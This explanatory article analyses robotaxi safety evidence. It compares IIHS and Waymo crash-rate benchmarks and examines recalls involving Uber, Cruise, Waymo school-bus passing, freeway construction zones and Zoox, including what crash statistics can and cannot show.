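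IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and others sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. They kept the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. A deployed airbag was enough to include a crash, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not.

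Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The filter also left 50 crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but their crash rates can't be calculated because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The researchers counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, and human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. The resulting 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes belonged in the count, the reduction would be 36%. Chance matters less, because a count of 64 is compatible with a long-run average of 49 to 82, which corresponds to a reduction of 59% to 75%.

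Waymo's own researchers found larger reductions over 56.7 million driverless miles. In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo uses the same methods on its safety page, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences published there, and the last column allows only for chance in Waymo's counts:

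| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

People in these cities drive billions of miles, so their crash rate contains little random error. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's much smaller crash counts, and it shrinks as Waymo drives more miles. Over 71.1 million miles, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes, compared with about 117 expected for human drivers, and the interval for the reduction ran from 59% to 80%.

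### Which drivers to compare with

A confidence interval doesn't allow for a badly chosen benchmark, and the benchmark matters a great deal here. The two sources disagree sharply about individual cities:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower | 0.56 | 1.95 |
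| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower | 0.52 | 3.25 |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in crashes of the four cities in Waymo's figures, but nearly the smallest in IIHS's, which include little data for Austin. Some disagreement is expected because the sources cover different periods and kinds of crash. But Waymo's injury rate varies by a factor of less than two between these cities, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three, so Waymo's ranking of the cities mostly reflects the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts each benchmark for where in the city its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. This adjustment is sensible, but it strongly affects the result. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were half as high, the reduction there would still be 80%.

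Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for unreported injury crashes, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes.

A less obvious mistake is to compare crash rates that use different units. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the national rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the IIHS figure of 1.3 is comparable to the 3.3, which gives a reduction of about 60%. Comparing it with the 1.9 would give a reduction of only about a third.

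All of these benchmarks include drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, which is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis have made a city's streets safer. The UN and Chinese rules set a harder standard, a competent and careful driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be 64%, which is still large. Waymo's advantage is nearly as large against newer cars with better safety equipment. In an insurance study over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

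The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles so far, and it doesn't adjust for time of day. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one where the robotaxi caused two other cars to collide, because police records likewise omit human drivers whose vehicles weren't touched.

### Deaths, and the part that belongs to perception

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. That distance is almost the same as the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be required of a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025, however, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, and after one death the required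 distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural highways. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths and reports them only together with serious injuries.

The crash rate also measures the performance of the whole vehicle, not just its perception. Waymo says its system is designed to avoid or reduce the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, drunk driving and distraction. A car that avoids speeding and distraction could have fewer crashes than the average driver even with mediocre perception. And excellent perception could not prevent most crashes in which someone else hits a stationary robotaxi.

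The crash rate also cannot show that perception has got worse. Suppose missed detections caused two of the seven crashes that injured pedestrians, and an update doubled the frequency of such misses. Over another 271 million miles, Waymo would have nine of these crashes instead of seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At two million miles a week, the pace NHTSA gave in October 2025, driving those miles would take more than two and a half years.

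Waymo pools all its software versions and hardware generations in these figures to get enough data. The pooled figures are good evidence about the service as a whole in the cities where it has run for years. They are weaker evidence about a city with different streets, or about the sixth-generation cars, which have 13 cameras where the fifth generation has 29. They provide no evidence about another company's fleet. Waymo bases its claim that a new release is safe enough on its safety case rather than on the crash rate, and treats the crash record as a later check.

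### Tempe and San Francisco

Investigators have explained two older failures in far more detail than any recent one. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, reconstructed the car's data in its 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
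|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary or continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was more than 100 metres away and the car was travelling at about 45 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's design also made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software finally identified a collision course, it suppressed any response for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking. If the car had braked hard at once, it would have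 hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. The safety operator, who was supposed to brake in such a case, was looking at a phone.

The failure thus combined unstable classification, a tracker that discarded useful information, a missing requirement and a deliberate delay. It happened on a regular test route, well within the conditions in which Uber was running its cars. Uber later changed the tracking and removed the delay, then replayed the recorded sensor data through the new software. The new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have braked half a second after that classification. The replay is a fair test of the repair for this scene. The NTSB did not explain why the classifier's output kept changing, and the repair did not require an explanation, because a tracker that keeps an object's history can cope with changing classifications.

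The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 also involved a person whom the software lost track of. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise blamed the subsystem that detects collisions, which had classified the impact as coming from the side. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had her legs in view until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

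The street was an ordinary part of Cruise's service area. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that a car running the updated version would have remained stationary. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so road testing could easily have missed the defect.

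Days before the October crash, Cruise published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over the cars' first million driverless miles, and the events of that month did not make that figure false.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in most American states must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a bus that was doing so. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it knew of only this incident but thought others were very likely, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

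The Austin school district had documented 19 cases by 24 November. The agency asked Waymo in an email (Tanya Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) whether the company would stop running its cars when children travel to and from school, as the district had requested. Doing so would have restricted the ODD.

American manufacturers explain a recall in a Part 573 report, which they write themselves and NHTSA publishes. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to keep waiting for school buses to an interaction between old and new software. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that was correctly waiting for a school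 bus as blocking it, and the car would then move on.

On this account, perception had worked, since the car was already yielding to the bus. Waymo blamed prediction and the priorities built on it. The streets, daylight and buses were part of its normal service, so the failure occurred inside the ODD. The failure also shows how an update can weaken earlier evidence. The feature had not caused this behaviour until another part of the software changed, so the miles driven before September could not have revealed the problem.

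Waymo installed a repair on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It wrote that this followed "successful validation", but did not describe the tests or give the number of buses or the pass mark. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

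NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the best account of a failure after the repair. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

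The January incident had a different cause from the September one, although the two would have looked alike to a witness. In September, by Waymo's account, the software misjudged what the bus needed. In January the software was uncertain enough about the bus or its signals to request help, and a human gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined why the software requested help, so perception may have contributed this time. Even a fully effective repair to the prediction software might not have prevented the January incident.

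In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall has worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 Waymo cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the company had finished installing the repair. The agency still has to determine what caused them.

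NHTSA's statement that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software repair is hard to interpret without the numbers. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost 51 weeks after that. If 60% of the incidents came after the repair, the weekly number fell by nearly three quarters. If 90% did, it rose by about 60%. Changes in fleet size and the summer holidays would also complicate the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do the calculation. The same blog quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. A citation requires a camera or a witness and an official who acts on it, so the number of citations is at best a rough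 guide to the number of buses passed.

None of these incidents led to a collision. In a separate incident on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's opening summary, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as they emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, detection worked, and the open question is whether the planner should have made the car drive more slowly past double-parked cars with children nearby.

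### Closed freeways and a flooded road

Waymo's filings on freeway construction zones are much less clear about what went wrong. Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software of 3,871 cars in June.

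In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described the defect as wrongly giving priority to other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning failure and the second a perception failure, but the wording does not specify whether one or both occurred in the Bay Area. For Phoenix, Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. The form's field for the cause was still empty in the version Waymo submitted on 2 July.

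Engineers need more and better training images if the network didn't recognise a row of cones, but new images won't help if it recognised the cones and the planner gave them lower priority than another hazard. Waymo appears to have worked on both problems. According to the July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. This is reasonable engineering, but if the incidents stop, it will be difficult to tell which change stopped them.

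The approved service included freeways, where roadworks are common, so these failures again happened inside the ODD. Twelve of the 13 cars made the error on two days. Cars running the same software can all fail at the same closure, so the 13 events are closer to three independent failures. This clustering also makes weeks without an incident weak evidence of a repair, since the fleet may not have encountered a difficult closure in that time.

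Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, without publishing how it had validated the change. Nine days of road testing alone could not have validated it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of such events has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, a fleet must drive as many miles without one as would previously have produced 30. At 13 events in about six months, that is roughly 14 months of driving, even if the events were independent. Replaying the recorded closures through the new software would be far quicker, and simulation can add variations of them. An outside reviewer would want to know how many closures Waymo used and how many of them its engineers had not seen while working on the repair.

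In a May 2026 recall, by contrast, Waymo did separate detection from response. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The failure was therefore in the planned response, which was too weak, rather than in perception.

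Waymo's interim remedy was to narrow the ODD. On the same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Until then, the ODD had permitted driving in those conditions, so the car was inside it when it reached the water. Narrowing the ODD is the easiest kind of repair to check, because a reviewer only has to confirm that the cars stay away and doesn't need to understand how the network works. But it depends on predicting where floods will occur, and a company can't keep its cars away from school buses or cyclists in the same way.

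### Zoox and the person beside the car

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, runs a much smaller fleet and recalled its software four times in 2025, for defects spread across the whole system. In one of the crashes behind the first recall, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas detected a cyclist alongside it and braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to NHTSA's chronology. In *Recall 25E029000*, Zoox blamed an "inaccurate prediction" about vehicles that approach slowly from the side and then stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers another recall, which followed a wide right turn in which a robotaxi partly crossed into the opposing lane.

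In May 2025, a rider on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* records that the robotaxi then started to move. According to the official defect summary, the software may fail to detect a person right next to the vehicle. Sensors often have a poor view of the ground beside a car, and a person lying there looks very different from the upright pedestrians in most training images. Nobody was dragged, unlike in the Cruise crash, but the scene was otherwise very similar. The Cruise crash had been public for 19 months, so one company's recall evidently doesn't ensure that another company tests for the same situation.

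In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software of all 105 robotaxis it had on public roads. It wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* traces the recall to an incident on 20 June, when one car had trouble in smoke near a fire, braked and stopped. The update added smoke detection, so the earlier software seems to have had no specific means of recognising smoke, which the cars could meet on any street. If so, no test of a smoke detector could have exposed this gap in the specification, which became visible only at the scene of a fire.

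Tesla's case about cameras in glare and fog differs from all of these because a human was supposed to be supervising.

### How both records can be true

The crash statistics do not contradict the recalls, because a crash rate counts only collisions, and illegally passing a school bus is not a collision. Suppose that a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year and illegally passes 50 school buses, and that one such pass in 500 injures a child. These passes would cause an expected 0.1 injury crashes a year, compared with 67 from all causes at Waymo's overall rate. They would add only 0.15% to the total, so doubling the number of illegal passes would barely change the fleet's crash rate.

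Encounters with stopped buses make up a very small share of driving and cause little harm on average, so even a high error rate in them adds little to the risk sum in the safety case. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses in that year, it would have failed in 5% of those encounters, a rate that would be unacceptable in any test slice.

For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi in San Francisco or Phoenix, the crash rate is a better guide than the recalls. Waymo's most relevant figure is probably the rate of airbag deployments in the Waymo itself, which is 95% below the human benchmark. No plausible change to the benchmark would eliminate a difference that large. The recalls should make little difference to this choice, since none of the school bus incidents hurt a passenger. They matter more to parents whose children take the bus, and those parents cannot choose which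 cars drive past it.

Suspending Waymo's whole fleet would be hard for a regulator to defend on safety grounds. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. The fleet drives two million miles a week, so moving those trips to average drivers would lead to around six more injury crashes a week. A regulator can instead restrict driving near schools at certain hours, or on freeways, and lose only a small part of that benefit. Waymo itself introduced restrictions like these for freeways and floods within a day or so.

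The repeated failures deserve more weight than the crash rate when a regulator decides whether to allow a new city or a major software release. If a company repairs a defect, reports successful validation and then has the same kind of incident again, its validation may have missed the problem, and it relies on that validation for every other update. It is also possible that the repair worked and the later incidents had other causes, as on 12 January. To tell which explanation is right, NHTSA would need to know, for every software version, how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met, how many they passed and the cause of each pass. Waymo can probably produce this data, because its cars record their surroundings constantly. Publishing it would be more useful than publishing the citations or the miles driven.
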